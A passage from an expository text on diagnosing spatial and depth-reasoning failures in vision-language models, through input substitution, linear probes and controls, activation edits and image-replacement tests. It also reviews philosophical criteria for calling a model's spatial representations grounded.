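To answer a question about a gap, a model has to measure widths in the picture, estimate depths, convert these to positions on the floor and apply the definition of "fits". Supplying the correct value at one step shows whether the fault lies before or after it. Dan did this for the "fits" statements in the medium set:

| Input | Gap, Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap, GPT-5.5 | Gap, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
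|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | +32 | +65 | +45 |
| Picture and exact pixel measurements | +15 | +68 | +42 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and depths | +10 | +17 | +20 |
| Floor coordinates and exact definitions, no picture | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Exact pixel measurements didn't help GPT-5.5, but adding depths closed most of its gap, so its main problem was estimating depth. Claude Opus 5.5 got most of its improvement from the pixel measurements alone. With floor coordinates and exact definitions, all three models got 99% to 100% of the statements right across the five relations. Without the definitions, they got 92% to 96%, mainly because they read "between" and "touching" differently.

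A gap could also persist because the new input still lacks necessary information. Dan checked this with a program that answered from the same text as the models. Given pixel measurements and depths, it got 97% of the "fits" statements right, so missing information did not cause most of the models' remaining errors. In a related test, he supplied the pixels where objects met the floor and an exact rule about angles for "between". On 99% of statements, GPT-5.5's answers matched the result of applying that rule to angles in the picture, so it calculated correctly but without converting the pixel positions to positions on the floor.

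On the same test, Qwen3-VL-235B and four other models scored no more than 68% even when given coordinates. Their difficulty may lie in reasoning about the relations, so Dan doesn't interpret their gaps.

In a system with separate tools, an engineer can replace each part in turn. Besides swapping the detector's boxes for reference boxes, Grange and Glantz replaced the model itself with a script that always called the right tools:

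| Task | Model alone | Tools with best detector | Tools with reference boxes | Script with reference boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Object size | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Nearest object | 39% | 67% | 92% | 95% |
| Direction | 26% | 73% | 80% | 100% |

For object size, nearly all of the remaining error came from the detector, whose estimate of an object's longest side was typically 14% off, so training the VLM further would hardly help. For direction, the VLM caused more of the error than the detector did. The script got 89% with the detector's boxes, so the detector accounted for 11 points of error. The VLM lost another 16 points, largely by answering without calling a tool.

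Replacing one part can also expose a mistake in how distance is defined. With the same reference boxes, measuring between object centres gave an average error of 64 cm, because the benchmark's answers are distances between surfaces. Measuring between surfaces reduced the error to 8 cm.

Evaluators can still blame the wrong part of a system if the connections between parts are faulty. When Grange and Glantz let the model choose the order of the tools, it often repeated a failed call. The original error messages indicated only that a box was missing. After Grange and Glantz rewrote the messages to identify the missing step, without changing the model or its tools, errors in an 80-question test fell from 138 to 36, and the distance score rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

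## Testing whether internal depth representations are used

Grange and Glantz could locate the faulty part of their system by swapping one tool for another. A VLM that answers directly has no separate tools to swap, but researchers who have its weights can read and change its *internal states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Reading them can reveal a case like the third warehouse model, which represented the correct distance of 5 m but replied "about 2 metres". Researchers can test whether the answer depends on what the states contain by changing them.

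### Reading depth with a linear probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a network's internal states. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its basic form:

estimate = W × h + b

Here h is the internal state, and W and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used probes to look for depth in a vision transformer trained only to name what is in a photograph. The network cuts each picture into 196 patches and holds 768 numbers per patch at every layer. Sanghavi ran indoor photographs from NYUv2 through it, saved these numbers, and used the average sensor depth of each patch as the correct answer. Sanghavi then fitted a separate probe for each layer on 675 photographs and tested the probes on 654 others, because a probe with 769 adjustable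 numbers can fit accidental patterns in its training pictures. The lowest average error was 0.88 m.

A probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal states, can recover depth even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a model's state had only two numbers, the distance to a crate and the most common answer in the training text, and the later layers read only the second. A probe would recover the distance perfectly, but the distance would have no effect on the answer.

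The network may not have learned this information in training. When Sanghavi gave the same network random weights, the probe's error at the same layer was 1.12 m, so training had reduced it by only about a fifth. A random network still passes on each patch's position, which the probe could use to estimate depth because objects at the bottom of an indoor photograph are usually closer than those at the top. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of language models and geometry, makes the general point that high probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a model learned the representation in training.

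### Controls for a probe

Other controls test for other easy explanations of a high score:

| Control | Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assign the training answers to items at random | Chance, or one answer being more common |
| Control task | Give each type of object one arbitrary label | The probe memorises object types |
| Unseen pairs | Test on combinations of objects absent from training | The probe learns that cups are usually nearer than sofas |
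| Flat measurements only | Fit the probe to height in the picture and apparent size | Image cues are enough |
| Random weights | Probe the untrained network | Position in the picture is enough |
| Replaced image | Keep the question but change the picture | The question gives the answer away |

With shuffled labels, a probe can learn only how common each answer is. A control task is stricter because it gives every item of one type the same label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the use of control tasks in language research, where a probe can score highly by memorising words. For depth, a researcher could label every chair "near" and every lamp "far", regardless of distance. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the true ones, its success on the true labels may come from recognising objects.

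Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer. If there are 30 layers, the best of the 30 scores is partly due to luck. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) avoids this problem by using one part of the data to choose the layer and another to score it.

### Removing, swapping and adding

A probe's weights define a *direction*, the particular combination of numbers that it reads. Researchers can remove this direction from a state. If w is the direction scaled to length 1, then:

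new state = h − (h · w) × w

When Sanghavi removed the direction that the depth probe reads at layer 8, the probe's error rose from 0.88 m to 1.60 m, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. But any probe is expected to do worse without the information it reads. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows only that the direction matters to the probe, not that the network uses depth to classify pictures.

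A better test measures how the edit affects the model's own answers. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, a 2026 study of questions about diagrams, reports that replacing the most readable states with the average state made four VLMs worse at identifying colours and shapes. These states therefore contributed to those answers. On some other questions, the models were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall and the test could not show whether they used those states.

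Researchers can also copy internal states from one run of a model into another. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a photograph and its mirror image, then copied some states from the mirrored run into the original one. If the copied states carry the object's position, the answer should switch between "left" and "right". Copying the states of the picture patches strongly affected the answer in early layers, while copying those of the text had more effect in later layers. Copying only the states of the words that name the objects affected the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models attach each object's position to its name and then reason with the words.

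To isolate the position, they placed objects at 16 points on a grid and recorded the model's internal state for each object's name. They subtracted each object's average state, then averaged the remainders over many objects to get one vector for each grid point, which they call a *spatial ID*. Adding and subtracting these vectors in new photographs reversed the model's preference between left and right in a median of about 64% of cases across 11 open VLMs of up to 14 billion parameters. Random vectors of the same size did so in 29.5%, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the state.

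In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing an object's height this way also changed whether the model placed it in front or behind. Min and colleagues found a similar overlap when they compared internal states for inputs that differed only in one spatial relation. Left and right had clearly opposite directions, but the directions for height and distance were often mixed. However, the paper by Kang and colleagues is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "front" or "behind", so we can't use it to confirm that the model treats higher objects as farther away.

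### An edit that worked without the picture

A successful edit shows that a direction can change the answer. It doesn't show that the information along that direction came from the picture. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, demonstrated the difference with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025. They used 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench about where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective, and gave the model two possible answers to choose from:

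| Answers | Questions | Best probe | Probe with shuffled labels | Model with the picture | Model with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 85% | 57% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 376 | 94% | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Front or back | 153 | 77% | 55% | 31% | 45% |

The probe did best on above and below, where the model itself did little better than guessing. The model seems to encode vertical position but not use it when answering. Liao and colleagues therefore amplified the vertical signal in layers 20 to 24, without retraining the model. Accuracy on above and below rose from 59% to 79%, while accuracy on left and right barely changed. The same kind of edit in layers 2 to 6 had no effect.

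Liao and colleagues then replaced every picture with a plain grey image of the same size. The model's accuracy on questions about above and below stayed at 60%, and the edit raised it by 19 points, compared with 21 with the original pictures. The edit had therefore strengthened something that didn't depend on the picture. The method section says they chose the strength of the edit on separate data, but an appendix says they tuned it on the test questions. That tuning may have inflated the gains, but it wouldn't explain why the edit still helped without the pictures.

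The edits also showed that the direction easiest to read need not be the one that affects the answer. Removing the probe's vertical direction left accuracy at 58%. Removing another direction, the difference between the average states for "above" and "below", reduced accuracy to 50%.

### Grounded, prior or inverted

Liao and colleagues use the grey image to sort judgements into three kinds. A judgement is *grounded* if accuracy is high with the picture and falls to chance without it, as for left and right. It is a *prior* if accuracy is the same with and without the picture, as for above and below. It is *inverted* if accuracy is below chance with the picture and returns towards chance without it, as for front and back. An inverted judgement still depends on the picture, because a model that ignored it would not be wrong so consistently.

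A grey image is an unusual input, and a model may react to it in unexpected ways, as one did in Meivar and colleagues' size experiment. Liao and colleagues therefore tried five replacements, including a real photograph that belonged to a different question of the same type. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on each of the two answers, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%:

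| Answers | Correct picture | Grey | Black | Noise | Scrambled patches | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 83% | 51% | 50% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Above or below | 70% | 70% | 70% | 67% | 61% | 69% |
| Front or back | 32% | 46% | 44% | 43% | 49% | 46% |

The wrong photograph is the most convincing control because it is an ordinary input with the wrong content. It led to the same conclusions as the grey image. Scrambling the patches was less consistent with these results, since it lowered the vertical score by nine points.

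Liao and colleagues attribute the vertical result to a bias toward answering "above". The model got about 99% of the "above" questions right but only 40% of the "below" ones. This bias can't fully explain the result, because a model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, not 70%. The names of the objects probably help too, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it. Object names may also account for much of the probe's 94% score. Fitting the probe to states from grey-image runs would show how much of that score depends on the picture.

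### Fourteen models and three benchmarks

Liao and colleagues repeated the behavioural tests on 13 more open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. These are some of the balanced accuracies with the correct picture:

| Model | Left or right | Above or below | Front or back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 95% | 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88% | 90% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83% | 70% | 32% |
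| Pixtral-12B | 71% | 75% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | 78% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71% | 66% | 48% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47% | 57% | 48% |

One paper classifies "above" and "below" as a prior in every capable model, even Qwen3-VL-8B at 95%. If that is right, the wording of the question nearly determines the answer, so these questions are a poor test of vision.

The inversion of front and back is less general than the paper's summary suggests. With 153 questions, guessing could produce scores between about 42% and 58%. Six of the 14 models scored clearly below this range, and the other eight fell within it. Larger models within a family tended to invert front and back more often, although Gemma-3-27B did so slightly less than the 12-billion-parameter version.

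The verdicts also changed with the benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had these balanced accuracies on two others:

| Question | Correct picture | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|
| In front or behind, objects on a table (What'sUp) | 99.5% | 48.5% |
| Which is closer to the camera (3DSRBench) | 72.8% | 49.4% |
| On or under a table (What'sUp) | 99.5% | 47.6% |
| Which is higher, real scenes (3DSRBench) | 56.1% | 54.1% |

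The model that gave inverted answers about front and back on ViewSpatial was therefore grounded on questions about nearby objects and about distance from the camera. Liao and colleagues call the distance questions "metric depth", but answering them requires comparing distances rather than estimating them in metres.

### A correct readout and a wrong answer

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen studied a different failure, in which a model appears to have usable depth information but follows an image cue. They rendered pairs of simple objects in a room and asked eleven open VLMs which object was closer. In some scenes the closer object was lower and larger, as in most photographs. In others it was either higher or smaller, and the other cue was neutral. Each condition had 500 scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.4% correctly when both cues were right,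 50.2% when size was misleading and 42.8% when height was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell from 98.6% when both cues were right to 7.4% when height was misleading.

For the probe, they averaged the states of the image patches covering each object and subtracted one average from the other:

z = v · (average state of A − average state of B)

A positive z means that A is closer. The direction v comes from scenes where the closer object was equally likely to be higher or lower, and larger or smaller, so neither height nor size alone could give the answer. On the scenes where height was misleading, this readout was correct 99.0% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's own answers were correct 42.8% of the time.

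Unlike Liao and colleagues' main probe results, this readout came with a direct test of whether it needed the picture. Zou and Marttinen kept the question and the objects' positions fixed and replaced the image:

| Qwen3-VL-8B, height misleading | Original picture | Grey image | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | 99% | 63% | 49% |
| Photographs | 83% | 40% | 40% |

The readout for photographs fell below 50% probably because it still received the objects' positions, which point to the wrong answer in this set. The readout also worked on combinations of objects absent from the probe's training data. About 92% of the test pairs had such combinations, and it was correct on 84.4% of these, compared with 84.5% overall.

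The near-perfect result in rendered scenes may overstate how well the model represents geometry. Those scenes contain artificial fog that thickens with distance and shading from a light at the camera, and the probe may have relied on these cues. The photographs have no added fog, so the 83% result on them is a better guide to performance on ordinary pictures.

### Strengthening the model's own readout

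To test whether depth information could change the answer, Zou and Marttinen increased the difference between the two objects. If z was positive, they added a multiple of v to the states of object A and subtracted it from those of object B. If z was negative, they did the opposite. The edit therefore followed the order read from the current picture and did not use the test item's correct answer. They chose the layer and edit strength using separate data.

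The table gives accuracy before and after the edit, rounded to whole percentages, for five of the nine models they edited:

| Model | Rendered, size misleading | Rendered, height misleading | Photographs, size misleading | Photographs, height misleading | Photographs, both cues right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 → 91% | 43 → 71% | 78 → 79% | 75 → 81% | 89 → 88% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42 → 84% | 7 → 47% | 53 → 65% | 47 → 62% | 86 → 85% |
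| InternVL3-38B | 39 → 45% | 24 → 32% | 71%, unchanged | 63%, unchanged | 88%, unchanged |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43 → 52% | 34 → 38% | 60 → 53% | 40 → 38% | 85 → 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33 → 53% | 47 → 57% | 64 → 57% | 53 → 47% | 87 → 78% |

In rendered scenes, the effect of the edit depended on its direction. Random directions left Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy nearly unchanged, and reversing the edit pushed the answers the other way. Writing the original direction at the position where the model produces its answer had little effect. Telling the model to ignore the two cues made it slightly less accurate.

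The gains on photographs were much smaller. On the 144 photographs with misleading height, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 5.6 points, or eight more correct answers. The edit reduced Gemma-4-12B's accuracy by 7.7 points when size was misleading (95% interval 2.4 to 13.3). In most of the new errors Gemma made when both cues were right, the readout had identified the closer object correctly, so a wrong readout wasn't the main cause. A direction that a probe can read may therefore have little useful effect on the answer.

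For photographs, Zou and Marttinen fitted v to depth estimates from Depth Anything 3, not to sensor measurements. The probe could have learned that network's mistakes, and v may reflect Depth Anything 3's depth estimates as much as the VLM's own representation of depth. However, they scored the VLM's answers against sensor depth, so an answer would not count as correct just because it matched a Depth Anything 3 mistake. The two objects in each pair also differed in depth by at least 0.4 m and by a factor of 1.2, so small sensor errors are unlikely to change their correct order.

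The edit shows that stronger depth information can change an answer, but it relies on outside help because a probe trained on labelled scenes sets its direction. The answers before the edit are better evidence of what the model normally uses. In those answers, Qwen3-VL-8B's preference for one object varied only weakly with the readout in rendered scenes but followed it quite closely in photographs. The photograph result suggests that the model normally uses this information or something closely related to it.

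The method also transferred poorly to other benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CV-Bench's depth questions fell from 95.7% to 93.5%. On 13 conflict questions from SpatialRGPT-Bench, it rose from 69.2% to 84.6%, a difference of only two questions.

### Supplying depth from outside

Vo, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown*, also tested whether depth can be decoded from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations. Their linear probe's error was twelve times as large at the last language layer as at the first, but a more flexible probe was as accurate at the last layer as the linear one had been at the first. They conclude that the depth information survives but becomes entangled with other information. The twelvefold increase is suspiciously large, though, because even a random network's error was only 1.3 times the trained network's in Sanghavi's experiment. The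 linear fit itself may have failed at the last layer.

Vo and colleagues then converted true depth maps into internal features and inserted them at the first language layer. The model's accuracy at judging which of two regions was closer rose from 75.5% to 88.6% on 5,669 pairs from NYUv2 photographs. The later layers can therefore use depth when it is supplied in a suitable form. But the inserted features came from the same sensor depths that determined the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the model normally extracts depth from a photograph.

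### Two pictures of front and back

Qwen3-VL-8B was the most inverted model in Liao and colleagues' comparison, with 22% on front and back. But it can't be reversing depth in general, because Zou and Marttinen found that it identified the closer object in 89% of photographs where both cues were right and at least 75% where one was misleading.

Reliance on image cues doesn't easily explain the 22% either. In Zou and Marttinen's photographs, when two objects were at clearly different heights in the image, the lower one was closer in 76% of pairs. If ViewSpatial's pictures are similar, a model that relies on height should answer mostly correctly.

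A more likely explanation is that the model and the answer key use "in front" differently. The phrase can mean closer to the viewer or farther ahead in the direction the camera faces, so the model could judge the distances correctly and still get most questions wrong. Liao and colleagues also suspect conflicting conventions, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored only 33% when they replaced "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther". This seems to rule out a wording problem unless they converted the labels from the same key, in which case a reversed convention would carry over. Comparing the answers with measured depths in the same pictures would settle this.

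The attempt to repair the inversion fits this explanation. Rotating Qwen3-VL-8B's states by about 180 degrees raised its accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%, close to the 78.6% that swapping every answer would have given. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, edits of this kind scored well below what swapping would have given, and only a trained edit produced a large improvement, so its errors may have a more complicated cause.

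If the convention caused the inverted verdict, that verdict is only weak evidence against the model's depth perception. The errors that Zou and Marttinen found are different, because they came from direct questions about which object was closer, and the answers changed when only the cues changed.

### Models with closed weights

Probes and internal edits require open weights. The models that Zou and Marttinen edited have at most 38 billion parameters, and none of these experiments examined the internals of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. For models without open weights, researchers have to work from inputs and answers, as Dan did in *CueClash*.

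The grey-image test works on closed models because it needs only a new picture and the same question. An engineer could run it on the warehouse robot's VLM, preferably with photographs of other shelves as a control. If the estimated distances stayed the same, the engineer would know they didn't come from the picture. If they changed, the model could still be relying on the height of the crate in the frame.

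## Criteria for calling a spatial representation grounded

The grey-image test shows whether the warehouse robot's VLM bases its distance estimates on the picture. Whether that is enough to call them grounded is partly a matter of definition. Some of the rival criteria concern only a model's outputs, while others concern its internal states or training history.

### Agreement within stated limits

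On the *measurement view*, a spatial output is grounded if it agrees with an independent reference, within a stated uncertainty and under stated conditions. In the warehouse, such a claim might be that 95% of the model's distance estimates are within 30 cm of the laser measurements for crates 2 m to 8 m from this camera in normal lighting.

The best argument for this view is that people judge other instruments the same way. The buyer of a laser rangefinder gets an accuracy figure and a list of operating conditions, and doesn't have to study the circuit board. The criterion also works for models with closed weights, and new measurements can prove a claim of grounding wrong.

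A weakness of this view is that a claim may depend on conditions nobody thought to state. The example omits the condition that the crates stand on the floor, so the first warehouse model could pass every test and the claim would still be false for a crate on a shelf. Makers of rangefinders know from physics that glass and bright sunlight can disturb a reading, but engineers have no comparable theory of neural networks for working out which conditions to list. The view also takes the reference as given, so it too faces the problem of coordination, though this rarely matters in practice for lengths.

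### Measuring one thing and not another

Psychologists face a harder version of this problem because honesty and intelligence, unlike distance, can't be measured directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that a test needs both *convergent validity*, meaning that its results agree with those of other methods of measuring the same thing, and *discriminant validity*, meaning that they don't agree too closely with measurements of something else.

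Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. Campbell and Fiske conclude that these results don't establish social intelligence as a separate ability.

To check both kinds of validity, they measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose the engineer sets out crates so that size and distance are unrelated. The VLM estimates the distance and height of each crate, a laser measures the distance and a tape measures the height. The correlations in this invented example are:

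| | Laser, distance | Tape, crate height | VLM, crate height |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, distance | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| VLM, crate height | 0.00 | 0.50 | – |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, the VLM's distances must correlate with the laser's well above zero, and they do, at 0.60. Second, this correlation must be higher than the one between the VLM's distances and the tape's heights, which differ in both trait and method, and it is. Third, it must be higher than the correlation between the VLM's distances and the VLM's own heights, but that is 0.65, so the VLM fails. Fourth, the traits should be related in the same way whatever the method. The VLM fails this too, because its distances and heights rise and fall together while the measured ones don't.

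Errors of scale could cause this pattern. A model that takes a scene to be 30% larger than it is overestimates both the distances and the heights in it. The table would therefore show a scale error that varies from scene to scene, but not a constant one, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. The engineer still needs limits of agreement to find a constant error.

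Campbell and Fiske treat independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only *reliability*, while showing validity requires agreement between very different methods. If a VLM's estimates agree across several viewpoints, that is therefore mostly evidence of reliability. Campbell and Fiske add that what counts as a trait depends on the tester's purpose. For example, an object's height in the frame is a nuisance variable in a test of depth but the quantity being measured in a test of position. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent revision of their framework, lists unclear distinctions between traits and methods among the problems that have limited its use.

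*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, the way they can measure a person's height, so they must rely on correlations between scores. Spatial tests have an advantage because an instrument can at least measure the distance the model should report.

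### Responding to distance

On the *tracking view*, a model's output must change when depth changes and stay the same when only a cue changes. The philosopher Karen Neander gave a precise form of this idea, which Balthazar illustrates with Neander's toad example in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. Certain cells in a toad's brain become active when a worm crawls past, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. A small, long strip of cardboard moving in the direction of its length also activates the cells, while food without that shape and movement doesn't, so the cells respond to shape and movement rather than to food.

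In general, a state responds to property D rather than property Q if two things are true:

- With D but without Q, the state would still have occurred.
- With Q but without D, it would not have occurred.

Let D be "10 m away" and Q be "lower edge 150 pixels below the horizon". The crate on the shelf 5 m away has Q but not D, and the first warehouse model still answers 10 m. If the shelf were 10 m away, the crate's lower edge would be only 75 pixels below the horizon. The crate would then have D but not Q, and the model would answer 20 m. The model fails both conditions, so it responds to position in the frame.

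Cue-conflict experiments test these conditions directly and can distinguish models that do equally well on ordinary pictures, which is a strong reason to prefer tracking to agreement alone as a criterion.

No experiment can make every cue conflict with the true depth at once, because all of a model's evidence about depth comes from features of the picture. If every feature changes to match a crate 10 m away, the result is indistinguishable from a picture of a crate that really is 10 m away. A model can ignore a misleading cue only if other cues still point to the right answer, so anyone claiming that a model tracks depth should name the cues that the test changed.

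Tracking can also be partial. When the camera tilted, MonoDepth's estimated horizon moved 71% as far as it should have, and the definition includes no threshold for deciding whether that is enough.

### Information, use and error

The *use view* concerns the inside of the model. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of internal states represents a property:

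- *Information*: the states carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: a state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding wrote about language models and properties such as grammatical number, but the criteria also apply to which of two objects is closer. A probe's success on new examples is evidence that the model's states carry this information. The amount of information is how much reading the state reduces uncertainty about the answer. If both objects are equally likely to be closer, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after reading the state, so a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits means that the states carry at least 0.7 bits of information. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent,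 because a better probe might succeed.

To test whether a model uses the spatial information in its states, a researcher removes that information, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the answers get worse. Removal is hard to confirm because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the states, so Harding requires the edit to reduce the information available to every plausible probe instead of just one. Leaving everything else alone is also hard, because the same states can carry several properties. Min and colleagues found that the directions for height and distance were often mixed, so an edit meant to remove depth might also remove height in the frame. If accuracy then dropped, the researcher wouldn't know which of the two the model had been using.

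These criteria help explain failures because they allow a representation to be wrong. If the later layers treat the sofa as closer because an earlier state wrongly indicates that it is, the fault is in the model's depth estimate. In Zou and Marttinen's experiment, the readout was often right while the answer was wrong. This points to a fault in the later steps, which needs a different repair from a fault in the depth estimate.

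Harding presents the criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and other authors would change them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. But results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed so much between benchmarks that it seems safer to name the task when making such claims. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds coherence and uniformity. For depth, coherence would mean that if the model represents A as closer than B and B as closer than C, it also represents A as closer than C. Uniformity would mean that the same way of reading depth from the model works for both rooms and streets.

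### A history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how an AI system's internal states could be about things in the world without relying on a person's interpretation. They call this *referential grounding*. Linking the word "bottle" to a representation of part of a picture isn't enough for them, because it only connects one representation to another. They require two things:

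- A state must carry information about something in the world through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so firing when no edge is present is an error. Correlation alone doesn't provide a standard for what counts as an error. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error because smoke has no function.

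Resemblance between a model's internal map and a room's layout isn't enough either, because it is easy to find a mapping between almost any two sets of things. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz makes a similar objection to a proposal to ground words by aligning a language model's vectors with a vision model's.

Under the two conditions, image input isn't enough to ground a model. CLIP, an early image-and-text model, learned only to match pictures with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for this training to have given it a standard of accuracy about the world. In a later blog post, they write that a model with pixel input "still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space". But they think a text-only chatbot can be grounded if its developers trained it further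 to give true answers, because success in that training depends on the facts.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this theory became credible through its application to animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Developers select language models for adequate language, so the models' connection to the world comes from the people who rate them. If raters reward "about 3 metres" because it sounds plausible, the training selects for plausible numbers. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from great skill with language.

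The objection is strong against a VLM whose distances come from text and human ratings. It seems weaker against a depth network trained on laser readings, because training penalized differences from a physical measurement. Cojocariu would probably not call that network grounded either, since he treats grounding as something organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them.

Another objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such states are grounded, because they don't claim that grounding brings understanding. The bigger practical problem for evaluators is that they can't apply a test of training history to a proprietary model if its developer doesn't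 disclose the training data.

### Distance or height in the frame?

As long as every crate stands on the floor, the first warehouse model has a state that varies with both the crate's distance and its position in the frame. The question of which one the state represents is what philosophers call the *distality problem*. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, gives the example of a mental state that occurs whenever a person sees a cow. The cow causes a cow-shaped image on the retina, and the image causes the state. The problem is to explain why the state is about the cow and not the image.

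The philosopher Fred Dretske's answer requires more than one route to the same state. Suppose a kangaroo rat enters the same state whether it sees a rattlesnake or hears one. The state is then about the snake, because the snake is common to both routes, while the image and the sound each belong to only one.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, relies on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to register a stable property even when the image varies. The toad's cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32, so what these cases have in common is the object rather than any particular image size.

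Someone could still claim that the state represents a long list, such as "this image or that image or that sound". Schulte replies that we should prefer the cause that is least like a list. Garson finds this rule arbitrary and prefers Dretske's observation that some animals keep learning new signs of the same thing, so no fixed list would be right. Schulte defends his solution in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

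Under either solution, nothing makes the first warehouse model's state represent distance rather than position in the frame, because the model answers 5 m when, and only when, an object's lower edge is 300 pixels below the horizon. A different model might reach the same "5 m" state for a crate on the floor, a crate on a shelf and a crate seen by a tilted camera, which are all at the same distance but at different positions in the frame. Cue conflicts supply the variation needed to tell the two models apart.

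For theories that depend on selection, the timing of the conflicts also matters. Balthazar imagines a species whose surroundings never varied, so a certain property of objects always produced the same pattern of light. Its visual system could have coped with other patterns but never had to. Both the property and the pattern were present every time the system proved useful, so Schulte's theory can't determine which of them the system represents. Later success in more varied surroundings doesn't change that history. Balthazar considers this a minor objection that Schulte could probably repair.

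A depth network trained with one camera, at one height on one kind of car, has a similar history, though this comparison is an inference, since Balthazar writes about animals. Such a network might pass a cue-conflict test, and so track distance, even though nothing in its training favoured distance over position in the frame. Training with many cameras at different heights and angles would break the link between the two. An engineer can usually rely on the test for conditions like those tested, but the training history matters more for predicting how the network will behave in untested conditions.

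### What pseudo-labels select for

The same question arises for a VLM trained on another network's depth estimates, known as pseudo-labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss pseudo-labels, so what follows is an inference from their account.

One account distinguishes a model's *proximate function*, the immediate task of its training, from its *ultimate function*, the broader goal that the task serves. SpatialVLM's immediate task was to reproduce answers calculated from ZoeDepth's depth maps, including the maps' errors. On this reading, the training selected the model to track ZoeDepth's output.

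The developers' broader goal was to estimate real distances, and they used ZoeDepth because its output carries information about those distances. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow grounding through long chains like this one. For example, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the words from others. On this reading, when the model copies an error from ZoeDepth, it is wrong about distance.

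The theory doesn't clearly settle which function counts, but an experiment can show what the VLM follows now. An engineer can collect pictures where ZoeDepth and a laser disagree, and treat ZoeDepth's estimate as one more cue. If the laser reads 4 m, ZoeDepth gives 5 m, and the VLM usually answers about 5 m, the VLM follows ZoeDepth.

### From weaker claims to stronger ones

The criteria support different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence:

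| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reference on this benchmark | A better score than a constant answer or answers given without the picture | A faulty answer key, or test questions in the training data |
| Agrees with real distances under these conditions | A reference with independent errors, limits of agreement, and enough separate scenes | An error shared with the reference, or failures in new scenes of the same kind |
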